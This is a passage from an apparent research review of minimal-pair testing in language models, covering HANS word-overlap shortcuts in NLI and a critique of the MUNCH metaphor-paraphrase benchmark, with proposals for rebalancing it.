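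The 100 percent score did not hold when some templates were missing from the added data. BERT trained with the non-entailed passives but without the entailed ones scored 0 percent on the entailed passives, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". A second check used an outside set of sentences that compare two animals, again with the same words in a different order. The added training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. A model trained on minimal pairs is therefore likely to get a misleadingly high score when tested on more pairs of the same kind.

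### The same training, different results

Later runs of the experiment produced similar scores on MNLI but different scores on HANS. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI in the standard way, with three random seeds. It averaged 84.61 percent on MNLI and 52.41 percent on HANS. The HANS average combines near-perfect accuracy on entailed items with very low accuracy on the rest: 9.53 percent on overlap items, 1.44 on subsequence items and 5.33 on constituent items. Reporting only the overall HANS score would hide this difference and make the model look as if it were guessing.

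The 9.53 percent average had a standard deviation of 9.78 points. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, show that such wide variation is normal. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI, but they ranged from 5 to 55 percent on the non-entailed overlap items and from 0 to 66 percent on the subject-object swaps. Their explanation is that many solutions fit the training data equally well and nothing in the training favors one over another. So a single training run can't show that one kind of model relies on overlap more than another, unless the difference is very large.

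The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is probably large enough. With the same three seeds, RoBERTa got 80.51 percent of the non-entailed overlap items right, 30.23 percent of the subsequence items and 40.67 percent of the constituent items. Better pretraining evidently weakened the overlap rule, the crudest of the three, the most.

### Other ways to write the pairs

HANS uses templates, but test writers have several alternatives, and they differ mainly in who makes the change and what it alters.

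The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque and colleagues introduced in 2012, uses twin sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Both twins offer the same two answers and each answer is right once, so a model that always chooses the trophy scores no better than chance. The woman-and-puppy pair has this form, as do the pairs in Fig-QA, a test of figurative language. Such twins are hard to write because the changed word must reverse the answer without being associated with either option.

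Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word. If a man is holding a saxophone in the premise, a hypothesis with "instrument" is entailed and one with "guitar" is a contradiction. Both hypotheses have the same word overlap with the premise, and word similarity doesn't reliably distinguish them, because "saxophone" and "guitar" appear in similar contexts. This design is the closest to a substitution test for metaphor. It takes little effort and shows clearly which word the model got wrong, but it tests little besides knowledge of single words.

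At the other extreme, a pair can keep every word and change only the order. PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a dataset for testing whether models can identify paraphrases. Many of its pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A measure that ignores order cannot separate the true paraphrases from the false ones. This design has limited use for figurative language because order seldom decides what a metaphor means. There are exceptions, such as "My lawyer is a shark", which becomes a literal statement suited to a children's story when the nouns are swapped.

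To build contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to the test items of established datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. The edited items keep the variety of the original data, which templates lose. But editing takes experts' time, so contrast sets tend to be small, and the experts will mostly cover the weaknesses they already suspect.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) gave crowd workers a similar task. Each worker received a text and a new label and had to edit the text to fit the label, without unnecessary changes. This counterfactual rewriting produces enough material for training as well as testing, but the data also reflects the workers' writing habits, as it did in SNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their own rewritten items out of training partly because such data can introduce its own artifacts.

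| Design | What the writer changes | Speaks for it | Speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates (HANS) | Sentence structure | Large, exact control over each cue | Stiff sentences, easy to train for |
| Winograd twins | One word that reverses the answer | Both options are right once | Hard to write |
| Single-word replacement | One word of the premise | Cheap, errors are easy to locate | Tests single words |
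| Word order (PAWS) | Order only | Defeats every word-counting rule | Rarely suits metaphor |
| Contrast sets | Whatever an expert finds relevant | Natural, varied items | Slow and expensive |
| Counterfactual rewriting | Whatever a worker finds sufficient | Scales to training data | Workers leave new artifacts |

Judging by eye whether two sentences are minimally different is not enough for a test of metaphor, whichever design the writer picks. For one of the two benchmarks of everyday decisions in *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues rewrote each question so that a hidden constraint no longer applied. When they audited 100 of these pairs, only four met the standard they later adopted, which required a length difference of at most two words and a character similarity of at least 0.80.

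Their second benchmark, CORE-100, met the standard throughout. A typical edit changes "couch" to "lamp", so that the person no longer needs a vehicle to move it. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and at least four had to agree on the right action. Two auditors also checked that nothing else had changed. Only 100 scenarios passed. Machine-written edits need the same kind of check. A person reviewed 50 of Ravuru and Srivastava's NLI edits that a language model had approved as preserving the label, and found that five did not preserve it.

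### Large language models on HANS

HANS scores for large language models lag well behind the models themselves. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models from 2023 on 3,000 HANS items for each rule. The models had no special training for the task and saw no examples in the prompt. In this selection from the results, the first number is the percentage right on entailed items and the second on non-entailed ones:

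| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with plain overlap, but it still accepted about a quarter of the subsequences that did not follow from the premise. Llama 2 behaved much like BERT. Gemini-Pro's written reasoning sometimes followed the rule. For example, when the premise was that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and the hypothesis was that the professor recommended them, its output described the hypothesis as a restatement of the premise.

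Mistral-7B's results show why both numbers matter. On non-entailed overlap items alone, it beats GPT-3.5 by 96 to 84. But it also rejected almost half of the true entailments, and GPT-3.5 is slightly ahead on the average of the two halves, 77 to 75. Mistral-7B tended not to answer "entailment", which helps on the non-entailed items, the ones people usually call hard.

Adding three examples from MNLI to the prompt made some models much worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed overlap items fell from 84 to 39 percent, and the largest Llama 2 model's (70 billion parameters) fell from 41 to 4 percent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. That holds within the Llama 2 family when the prompt contains examples, but GPT-4, which scored highest without examples, hardly changed on overlap items when they were added. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually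 helped. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80 to 94 percent on non-entailed constituent items but lowered it from 74 to 61 percent on subsequence items.

These models are several generations older than those of late 2026, so their scores are little evidence of how current models would do. Research on HANS has not kept pace with newer models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still used it to look for overlap shortcuts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. HANS has also been public since 2019, so a high score from a new model could partly reflect exposure to its templates.

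Related tests provide evidence about newer models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests models with questions about sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", some with up to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences describe likely events and half describe unlikely ones, such as waiters delivering mail. Plausibility is a cue in the likely sentences, because a model that knows that dogs chase cats can answer without working out the grammar.

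Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 99 percent of the easiest questions about likely sentences with one nested clause and 95 percent about unlikely ones. With six nested clauses, its accuracy fell to 81 and 43 percent. Extended reasoning nearly closed this gap, raising accuracy to 95 and 92 percent. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on unlikely sentences as the nesting deepened. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, however, the models did slightly better with unlikely sentences than with likely ones, at 20 percent against 15.

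The likely and unlikely sentences have the same grammar but different words, so they are not minimal pairs. Some of the gap may come from odd or longer verbs, such as "prescribed medicine to". The study is still more directly relevant to metaphor than HANS, because a metaphor also pairs a verb with a noun it doesn't usually go with. Madhusudan and colleagues mention figurative language as an area where such associations may be unreliable.

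The CORE-100 results cover models from 2025 and 2026. In one of the questions behind the benchmark, someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the answer is to walk. Li and colleagues measure what they call selectivity:

*S* = *p*(constraint present) − *p*(constraint absent)

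Here *p* is how often the model picks the action that the constraint calls for, such as driving. A model that always answers "drive" gets every question of the first kind right but has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the constrained action in 100 percent of the cases where that action was right and 18 percent of those where it was wrong, for a selectivity of 0.82. It ranked fourth of ten models on selectivity but first on the usual one-sided score. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first on selectivity with 0.88, close to the human raters' 0.87, and GPT-5.4 had 0.61. These questions don't involve word overlap, but it is also true of pairs that do that a correct answer to one half means little without a correct answer to the other.

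*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) takes a different approach, deleting words from ordinary NLI items. With all nouns removed, GPT-4o kept 56 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49 percent and Mistral Large 3 36 percent, compared with 72 percent for a RoBERTa model trained on the dataset. On RTE, GPT-4o kept more than RoBERTa, at 48 percent compared with 19. Recent models can evidently still answer many damaged items, but this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a failed minimal pair, because the remaining words may support the right answer or the model may remember the item.

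### Whether such tests are fair

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to test sets built to make current models fail. They argue that this guarantees low scores and obscures the abilities the test should measure. They mainly criticize adversarial filtering, in which the builder collects candidate items and keeps those that a particular model gets wrong. A later model can score well just by making different mistakes, because the filtering removed the items that only the later model would fail. Filtering also removes the items that test skills the first model had already mastered.

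This is a fair criticism of a dataset like SEA-NLI, whose builders removed every item that DeBERTa-v3 solved. It applies much less to HANS. McCoy and colleagues started by guessing which rules models might follow, rather than by collecting one model's errors, and following those rules gives the right answer on half of their items. Bowman and Dahl accept expert-written sets for diagnosing specific failures and call contrast sets a promising direction. But they reject using diagnostic sets as general benchmarks, since experts tend to write about the phenomena they already find interesting. On that view, a HANS score shows whether a model follows three rules and shouldn't count as a grade for language understanding. I see no good answer to that objection, and builders of metaphor pairs should accept the same limit.

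Another complaint is that the sentences are unnatural. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran", and human readers find HANS harder than ordinary NLI. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues report that crowd workers got 76 percent of a sample right, compared with 92 percent for the same population on MNLI in earlier work. Three linguists who had not heard of the project got 97 percent. The crowd workers were about as accurate on entailed items (75 percent) as on non-entailed ones (77 percent), whereas almost all of BERT's errors were on non-entailed items, an imbalance that difficulty alone would not produce.

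People sometimes follow the subsequence rule too. In an older experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. A test writer should therefore collect human answers for each type of item, not just for the test as a whole.

### Errors in the other direction

HANS contains only hypotheses whose words all occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, wanted to know what happens across the rest of the range. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, sorted all of SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and measured accuracy for each label separately:

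| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
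| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The familiar bias toward "entailment" is severe when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and mostly disappears when one or two don't. When no words match, the models lean toward "non-entailment" and miss true entailments, such as the one from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. It may arise partly because a hypothesis in entirely new words requires more knowledge than one that repeats the premise. But RoBERTa, the stronger model, shows the same pattern in a milder form.

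Three methods for reducing overlap bias improved results on HANS but did not help with low-overlap entailments, so testing only on HANS would have made the problem appear to be shrinking. The bias seems to come from training on the task. When Rajaee and colleagues gave BERT NLI questions in fill-in-the-blank form, without any NLI training, it favored neither label. Training on a few examples biased it toward "entailment", and balancing those examples by overlap partly prevented this. There may be a similar reason why GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse with three MNLI examples in the prompt.

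The middle rows matter most for figurative language, because a hypothesis that replaces one word of a short premise never reaches full overlap. "She ate the novel" shares three of its four words with "She devoured the novel", which puts it in the 60-to-80-percent row, where BERT was about equally accurate on both labels. Yet RoBERTa did tend to accept high-overlap pairs in the idiom and metaphor data of Stowe and colleagues. The difference could arise because the swapped words in SNLI often conflict openly, as "men" and "women" do, while "devoured" and "ate" are close in meaning. If so, a writer who controls only the number of shared words leaves the more important cue, the similarity of the swapped words, uncontrolled.

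The reverse bias also affects how to write the apt paraphrases. If the writer tries to defeat the overlap rule by putting all the true hypotheses in fresh words, a model with the reverse bias fails for reasons that have nothing to do with metaphor. The remedy is to write a minimal pair at each level of overlap. For the premise "He attacked every point in her argument", four hypotheses are enough:

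| Overlap | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| High | He criticized every point in her argument | He praised every point in her argument |
| Low | The man found fault with all she said | The man found merit with all she said |

The two hypotheses in each row share the same number of words with the premise, so a model can't tell them apart by word overlap. Comparing the rows shows whether a model understands the metaphor only when the wording stays close to the original. However, a model could reject "praised" and "merit" as ordinary opposites without noticing that "attacked" is figurative. To test whether it notices, the false hypothesis has to match the literal sense of the verb.

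## Choosing wrong answers that follow the literal sense of a metaphor

Tong and colleagues built their Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset (MUNCH) around wrong answers that follow the literal sense of a metaphor. In one item, the model must choose which of two words could replace "ladder" in "Mark's promotions and progress up the company ladder" without changing the meaning. The correct answer is "hierarchy", since that is what Mark is climbing, while "steps" fits only a physical ladder.

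The design assumes that a model that interprets the metaphor will choose "hierarchy", while a model that compares single words will choose "steps". The second assumption is doubtful, because when the researchers measured similarity, the right words tended to be closer to the metaphorical words than the wrong ones were.

### Building the items

The sentences come from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, which draws on a four-million-word part of the British National Corpus. Its annotators marked which words are metaphorical but did not record what those words mean, so Tong and colleagues had to collect the paraphrases.

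To build MUNCH, the researchers first removed the most familiar metaphors. Crowd workers on an earlier project had scored the novelty of the corpus's metaphorical words from −1 to 1, and MUNCH excludes those below −0.3. The researchers set the cutoff low because they wanted a large and varied dataset, so many of the remaining metaphors are only slightly novel, and some are in dictionaries.

They also removed metaphors that no single word could replace. This excluded similes such as "like the back of my hand", compounds such as "rose-tinted", strings of metaphorical words such as "great leap forward", and names such as Nord Stream. MUNCH therefore does not test similes or multi-word idioms. The filters left 2,970 sentences, which average 26 words.

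For the right answers, the researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each sentence appeared with a blank in place of the metaphorical word, and five people filled the blank with one word. The instructions warned against trusting a thesaurus. In "The artist captured her perfectly", for example, "depicted" and "portrayed" are fine, but "imprisoned" changes the meaning. The workers found answers for all but 17 sentences and wrote more than 10,000 paraphrases. For 61 percent of the sentences, at least two people gave the same word. (Ye and colleagues later reused about 2,900 of the sentences in experiments on context and word order.)

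When an item needed a single best answer, the researchers took the most popular apt word and broke ties in favor of the word that most clearly belonged to the target domain. For example, one sentence mentions an "attack" on the "Pharisees" of British society, and the five workers each gave a different answer: "remarks", "views", "offense", "incursion" and "disagreement". The researchers chose "remarks" because it clearly belongs to argument, whereas "incursion" still belongs to battle. However, "remarks" loses the hostility of "attack".

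The wrong answers come from WordNet. For each metaphorical word, an annotator looked for senses more basic than the one in the sentence, such as the physical sense of "ladder". The annotator then went through the synonyms listed for those senses, or the more general terms if there were no synonyms. In an earlier master's thesis, Tong found that wrong paraphrases based on the basic sense were the hardest kind to tell from right ones.

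The annotation guidelines, which Tong reprints in the 2026 dissertation, required each wrong word to change the meaning, point to a more basic sense, and keep the sentence grammatical. For "Paula repeated, stunned", "sandbagged" qualifies because it comes from the sense of stunning someone with a blow. In "tell-tale signs of forgery", "communications" does not qualify as a replacement for "signs" because it has no necessary link to a physical sign. In "does not apply to Major", "cover" does not qualify as a replacement for "apply" because "cover to Major" is ungrammatical. The grammar condition guards against the flaw in FN+, where ungrammatical replacements revealed the label.

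Only 991 of the 2,970 sentences had a WordNet word that met the conditions. A second annotator, a doctoral student specializing in metaphor, worked through 200 of them, and agreement between the two annotators was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped sentences that lacked a good enough apt word and turned the remaining 728 into 1,492 items. None of the items come from conversation, although the full dataset includes it.

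Some of the wrong answers are debatable. "Progress up the company steps" is odd, but a reader could take "steps" as a new metaphor for levels of seniority. The guidelines classify ambiguous sentences as inapt because such sentences may not convey the original meaning. Tong and colleagues report no human scores on the finished items, so it is hard to know how many of a model's errors people would also make.

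### Two tasks and three early models

In the first task, paraphrase judgement, the model is given the sentence and two candidates, and it chooses the first, the second, both, or neither. The candidates are either single words or whole sentences with the word already in place. The prompt either doesn't mention metaphor, calls the sentence metaphorical, or points out the metaphorical word. Together these variations make six conditions, and the researchers wrote three prompts for each.

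They tested LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-30B, two open models that Meta released in early 2023, and GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's text-davinci-003 version from late 2022. These models are long out of date, so the results are useful now mainly for what they reveal about the test. The table gives the average accuracy over three prompts in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Candidates | What the prompt gives away | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B | GPT-3.5 |
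|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Nothing about metaphor | 28 (18) | 21 (10) | 23 (10) |
| Words | The sentence is metaphorical | 30 (16) | 19 (9) | 20 (10) |
| Words | The word is metaphorical | 33 (18) | 21 (8) | 20 (8) |
| Sentences | Nothing about metaphor | 13 (6) | 14 (3) | 17 (7) |
| Sentences | The sentence is metaphorical | 12 (7) | 17 (3) | 16 (6) |
| Sentences | The word is metaphorical | 10 (8) | 27 (5) | 21 (2) |

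Picking one of four answers at random scores 25 percent on average, and 14 of the 18 averages are below that. The word version was mostly easier than the sentence version, although the researchers had expected it to be harder because the model has to put each word into the sentence itself. One likely reason is that the word prompts always highlight the metaphorical word, while most of the sentence prompts require the model to find a one-word difference between long sentences.

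Tong concludes in the dissertation that accuracy rose when the prompt identified the metaphorical word, but the table only partly supports this. In the sentence version, LLaMA-30B and GPT-3.5 improved, but LLaMA-13B got slightly worse. That prompt also both highlighted the word and called it metaphorical. In the word version, where every prompt highlighted the word, calling it metaphorical made no difference to LLaMA-30B and lowered GPT-3.5's average by three points. Highlighting the word therefore probably helped more than calling it metaphorical.

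The second task, paraphrase generation, has no answer options. The model supplies its own word, and the researchers check where the crowd workers' answers rank among the model's most probable ones. For "firmly" in "'You must stop visiting him,' Madame said firmly", the workers had suggested "strongly", "solidly" and "sternly". GPT-3.5 ranked "sternly" second and "strongly" fourth. The main score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is usually 1 divided by the rank of the best-placed human answer, averaged over all sentences. This sentence would score 1/2. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.54, LLaMA-30B 0.47 and LLaMA-13B 0.33.

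Some of the answers that didn't match were good. Where people had replaced "repulsive" with "revolting" or "disgusting", two of the models chose "odious". Others were mistakes. GPT-3.5 replaced "line" in "this number line" with "thus", and LLaMA-30B wrote "they all concurred the emphasis", which is ungrammatical although the word has roughly the right meaning. For "he touched both sides of the coin", GPT-3.5 offered "facets", which doesn't suit a coin, since it has only two sides. But "facets" is a common replacement for "sides" when people talk about a question or a problem. Wrong answers drawn from the literal sense would not reveal that a model uses a familiar figurative synonym where it doesn't fit.

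A metaphor's novelty had a small effect. In the judgement task, LLaMA-30B was wrong more often when the metaphor was more novel, as was GPT-3.5 in the generation task, but the average novelty of items answered correctly and incorrectly differed by only 0.03 on a scale two points wide. Genre mattered more for LLaMA-30B, whose best run scored 37 percent on academic sentences and 24 percent on fiction. The other models did not show this pattern in the judgement task.

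### What a model could score without reading

The four answers in the judgement task are far from equally common. In 1,072 of the 1,492 items, one word is apt and the other is not. In 375, both words are inapt, so "neither" is right, and in only 45 are both apt. Tong and colleagues publish these counts but compare the models only with the 25 percent chance level. The following calculation is this report's own:

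| Strategy | Expected right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "both" | 45 | 3.0% |
| Pick one of the four answers at random | 373 | 25.0% |
| Always answer "neither" | 375 | 25.1% |
| Toss a coin between the two words | 536 | 35.9% |
| Always pick the apt word when there is one, and never answer "both" or "neither" | 1,072 | 71.8% |

Tossing a coin between the two words earns an expected 1,072 / 2 = 536 points on the items with one apt word and none on the rest. This requires no knowledge of English, only the guess that "both" and "neither" are right less often than a single word. Always answering "A" gives the same expected score if the tester has randomized the order of the two words.

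*The MUNCH (Metaphor Understanding Challenge) Dataset* (2024), the record that describes the files, instructs users always to shuffle the two options. If someone forgot, and the apt word came first in every item, a model that always answered "A" would score 71.8 percent.

The 25 percent chance level is correct for a guesser with no preference among the four answers. But language models favor some answers over others, and a model that understands nothing can score 3 percent or 36 percent depending on which answer it favors. All 18 averages in the results table are below 35.9 percent, including the four above 25 percent. The highest, LLaMA-13B's 33 percent, is therefore not evidence of understanding by itself.

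A score below 25 percent isn't evidence of a literal reading, either. On HANS, scores far below chance showed that models were following the rule under test. Here, a model can score 14 percent by answering "both" too often, whatever its reason.

The number of items also overstates the evidence. The 1,492 items come from 728 sentences, about two each, and a model that misreads a sentence will probably get both items wrong. The margin of error is therefore likely to be wider than the 2.6 points that 1,492 independent items would give. If each sentence counted only once, it would be 3.7 points.

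### How the models went wrong

The researchers also counted every combination of correct answer and model's answer in each model's best run out of 18. LLaMA-13B got 677 items right (45 percent), which beats the coin toss. GPT-3.5 got 512 right (34 percent) and LLaMA-30B got 494 (33 percent), so neither beat it even with its most favorable prompt.

The counts suggest that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-30B could tell apt words from inapt ones. On items with one apt word, GPT-3.5 picked a single word 393 times and was right 373 times, or 95 percent. When they picked a single word on these items, LLaMA-30B was right 91 percent of the time and LLaMA-13B 76 percent. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-30B scored poorly because they answered "both" on more than 60 percent of all items, although that answer was right on only 3 percent.

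One way to separate a model's judgement from its preferred answer is to treat each item as two yes-or-no questions. "Both" accepts two words, "neither" rejects two, and a single choice accepts one and rejects the other. The last two columns below apply this to the published counts:

| Model (best run) | Accuracy | Right when it picked one word | Apt words accepted | Inapt words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
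| LLaMA-13B | 45% | 76% | 79% | 50% |
| LLaMA-30B | 33% | 91% | 95% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 95% | 94% | 64% |

The difference between the last two columns works like the selectivity measure in the car-wash study. It is 31 points for GPT-3.5, 29 for LLaMA-13B and 22 for LLaMA-30B. LLaMA-13B's accuracy is 11 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but it scores slightly lower on this measure. All three models separated apt from inapt words to some extent but accepted far too many inapt ones.

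On the items with one apt word, LLaMA-13B chose the right word 667 times and the wrong one 212 times. Tong and colleagues nevertheless say that it tended to treat one word as right and the other as wrong but did not seem able to tell which, because it answered "A" and "B" about equally often. That doesn't follow, since a perfect model would also answer "A" and "B" about equally often when the options are in random order.

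The researchers conclude more broadly that the models confused the source and target domains. How common this was in the larger models depends on what counts as confusion. LLaMA-30B preferred the literal word to the apt one on 4 percent of the items with one apt word, and GPT-3.5 did so on 2 percent. They accepted the literal word alongside the apt one far more often, at 53 and 60 percent.

LLaMA-30B answered "both" on 91 percent of the items where neither word was apt, compared with 71 percent where both were. If it simply tended to accept words too readily, it should have accepted apt pairs at least as often as inapt ones. It may instead have answered "both" when the two words were similar and picked one when they weren't. Inapt pairs may often be similar because both words come from literal senses of the same metaphorical word. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it answered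 "both" about as often when neither word was apt (59 percent) as when one was (60 percent).

If similar options do signal the answer, a model could do very well on MUNCH without reading the sentence. It would answer "neither" when the options are alike, since "neither" is the right answer to eight times as many items as "both", and otherwise pick the word closer to the metaphorical one. If both steps worked every time, this rule would get 1,447 of the 1,492 items right, or 97 percent. The steps surely wouldn't always work, but nobody has published the rule's actual score, and it would be an easy baseline to run.

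### The apt word is often the more similar one

MUNCH's main weakness is in the second step of that rule. Tong and colleagues expected the inapt words to be closer than the apt words to the metaphorical words, because the inapt words come from the metaphorical words' basic senses. They checked this by calculating cosine similarities with GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, for the 1,006 items in which every word had a vector. The apt words tended to have the higher similarity. The researchers call this surprising and suggest that it may reflect the many conventional metaphors in the corpus.

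That explanation is plausible because GloVe gives each word a single vector for all its uses. If people write about attacks in debates as well as in wars, the vector for "attack" will partly reflect the sense of criticism. The figurative meaning of a conventional metaphor therefore already affects the word's similarity scores, and a program can find it without using the rest of the sentence.

Rare words may be another cause. Several ordinary people could think of the apt words, while WordNet also lists words that hardly anyone uses. For "extending the Government's borrowing power", the choices in one item are "increasing" and "exserting". Word vectors for rare words are often poor, which tends to lower their similarity to everything. A model could also often be right by picking the more common word. A frequency baseline would show how often, but MUNCH's published analysis doesn't include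 one.

The effect of the similarity result depends on which shortcut a tester has in mind. Suppose a model always picks whichever word is closer to the metaphorical one. The design assumes that this model will choose the literal word and fail. In fact it will often choose the apt word and get the point. Its score depends on *p*, the share of the 1,072 items with one apt word in which that word is the closer one:

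score = 1,072 × *p* / 1,492

The rule would score 43 percent if *p* were 60 percent and 57 percent if *p* were 80 percent. It would match LLaMA-13B's best run if *p* were 63 percent. The researchers published a plot of the three sets of similarities, which overlap widely, but did not publish *p*. Calculating *p* requires comparing the two words within each item, which the plot doesn't allow.

Another shortcut is to accept any word related to the metaphorical one. A model that did this would accept both "hierarchy" and "steps", answer "both" nearly every time, and score close to 3 percent. MUNCH can detect this shortcut because it includes a "both" option, and the larger models' errors look more like this than like a preference for the closer word. But a model might also answer "both" because it favors the third option in a list. A few items with an unrelated word, such as "the company kettle",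 would help to settle this, since a model that accepts those too is not comparing meanings.

The claim that the inapt words show whether a model relies on lexical similarity is therefore too strong. A model can answer correctly by picking the more similar word, and a wrong answer may occur because the model accepts words too readily. The clearest evidence comes from items where the inapt word is the more similar one.

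### Rebalancing MUNCH

A tester can find those items with the same word vectors. For each item with one apt word, let *m* be the metaphorical word, *a* the apt word and *i* the inapt one, and calculate

*g* = cos(*m*, *a*) − cos(*m*, *i*)

Picking the closer word gives the right answer when *g* is positive and the wrong answer when *g* is negative. The simplest fix is to report the model's accuracy separately for items with positive and negative *g*, which requires no new items.

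In an invented example, *g* is positive in 700 of the 1,006 items and negative in 306, and a model gets 90 percent of the first group right but only 50 percent of the second. Its overall accuracy of 78 percent sounds respectable, but the 40-point gap between the groups suggests that it relies a good deal on similarity. If it scored 78 percent on both groups, similarity could hardly explain its accuracy.

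To get a single balanced score, the tester keeps all 306 items with a negative *g* and draws 306 with a positive one, so that the closer word is right half the time. The two groups should also have gaps of similar size. Otherwise one might contain mostly near ties and the other mostly large differences, and a model could exploit the large gaps while guessing on the rest. In the example, the model's balanced score would be 70 percent.

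This discards almost 400 items, but new ones can be made from MUNCH because most of its sentences have several apt words. For "No golden light bathed the red brick of the house", the crowd workers suggested "covered", "enveloped", "illuminated", "immersed" and "reached", and the inapt word is "cleaned". "Immersed" is probably close to "bathed", and "reached" is probably not. A tester can therefore choose an apt word that is either closer to "bathed" than "cleaned" is or further from it, without changing the sentence or the inapt word. The tester can also vary the inapt word, since WordNet often lists more than one usable option. Somebody still has to check that the less popular apt word is a good paraphrase.

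The tester can also give each item a literal twin. "The nurse bathed the wound" can have the same two options, "covered" and "cleaned", but now "cleaned" is right. Whichever option is closer to "bathed" is right in one twin and wrong in the other, so the balance no longer depends on one particular set of vectors. This is an advantage because a different set could give *g* the opposite sign, and the similarities between words in a language model may not match those in GloVe. As with the woman and the puppy, the tester still needs a further item to rule out choosing by the changed words, here "light" and "wound".

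Balancing similarity does not fix the uneven answers or the rare words. The tester can easily fix the uneven answers by dropping "both" and "neither" and using only the 1,072 items with one apt word. Chance is then 50 percent, and a tendency to accept everything can't affect the score. But the forced choice also hides that tendency, which was the most striking thing about the older models, so it is better to ask about each word separately and report how often the model accepts apt words and how often it accepts inapt ones. To deal with the rare words, the tester can match the two options for frequency, or at least remove items with words like "exserting" that most readers would need to look up.

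### Later scores

Tong's 2026 dissertation repeats the MUNCH experiments with the same three models and the same similarity check. Tong concludes that language models in general are not good at interpreting metaphors as mappings between domains. For single metaphorical words, the evidence for this conclusion comes from models from 2022 and 2023. The dissertation also tests a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, but on the different task of identifying which of nine intentions lay behind a metaphor. GPT-4 Turbo was right 43 percent of the time when given no examples.

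More recent MUNCH scores come from Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to play Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the others guess which words on the board it refers to. The aim was to make the models more creative, and MUNCH was one of ten tests before and after the training. Before it, the models scored as follows on the same 1,492 items:

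| Version of the task | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 60.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| Sentences, nothing about metaphor | 42.0% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Sentences, metaphorical word marked | 41.8% | 55.2% | 57.2% |

All nine scores were above chance, and even the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored far higher than the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's average. The models reasoned step by step before answering, which the older ones were not set up to do.

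Strangely, the smallest model has the highest score of all in the first row. The prompt may be responsible, because it describes the task as choosing which of two words best replaces the metaphorical one and only later lists "both" and "neither" among the options. A model that follows the description literally will always pick one word, which is a good strategy on MUNCH and can score up to 71.8 percent. To reach 60.8 percent this way, it has to pick the apt word in 85 percent of the items that have one. A larger model that also uses "both" and "neither" can lose points by choosing them too often. Counts of each answer, like those for the older models, would show whether this happened. The smallest model's lead vanished in the sentence versions, so it probably doesn't reflect a better grasp of metaphor.

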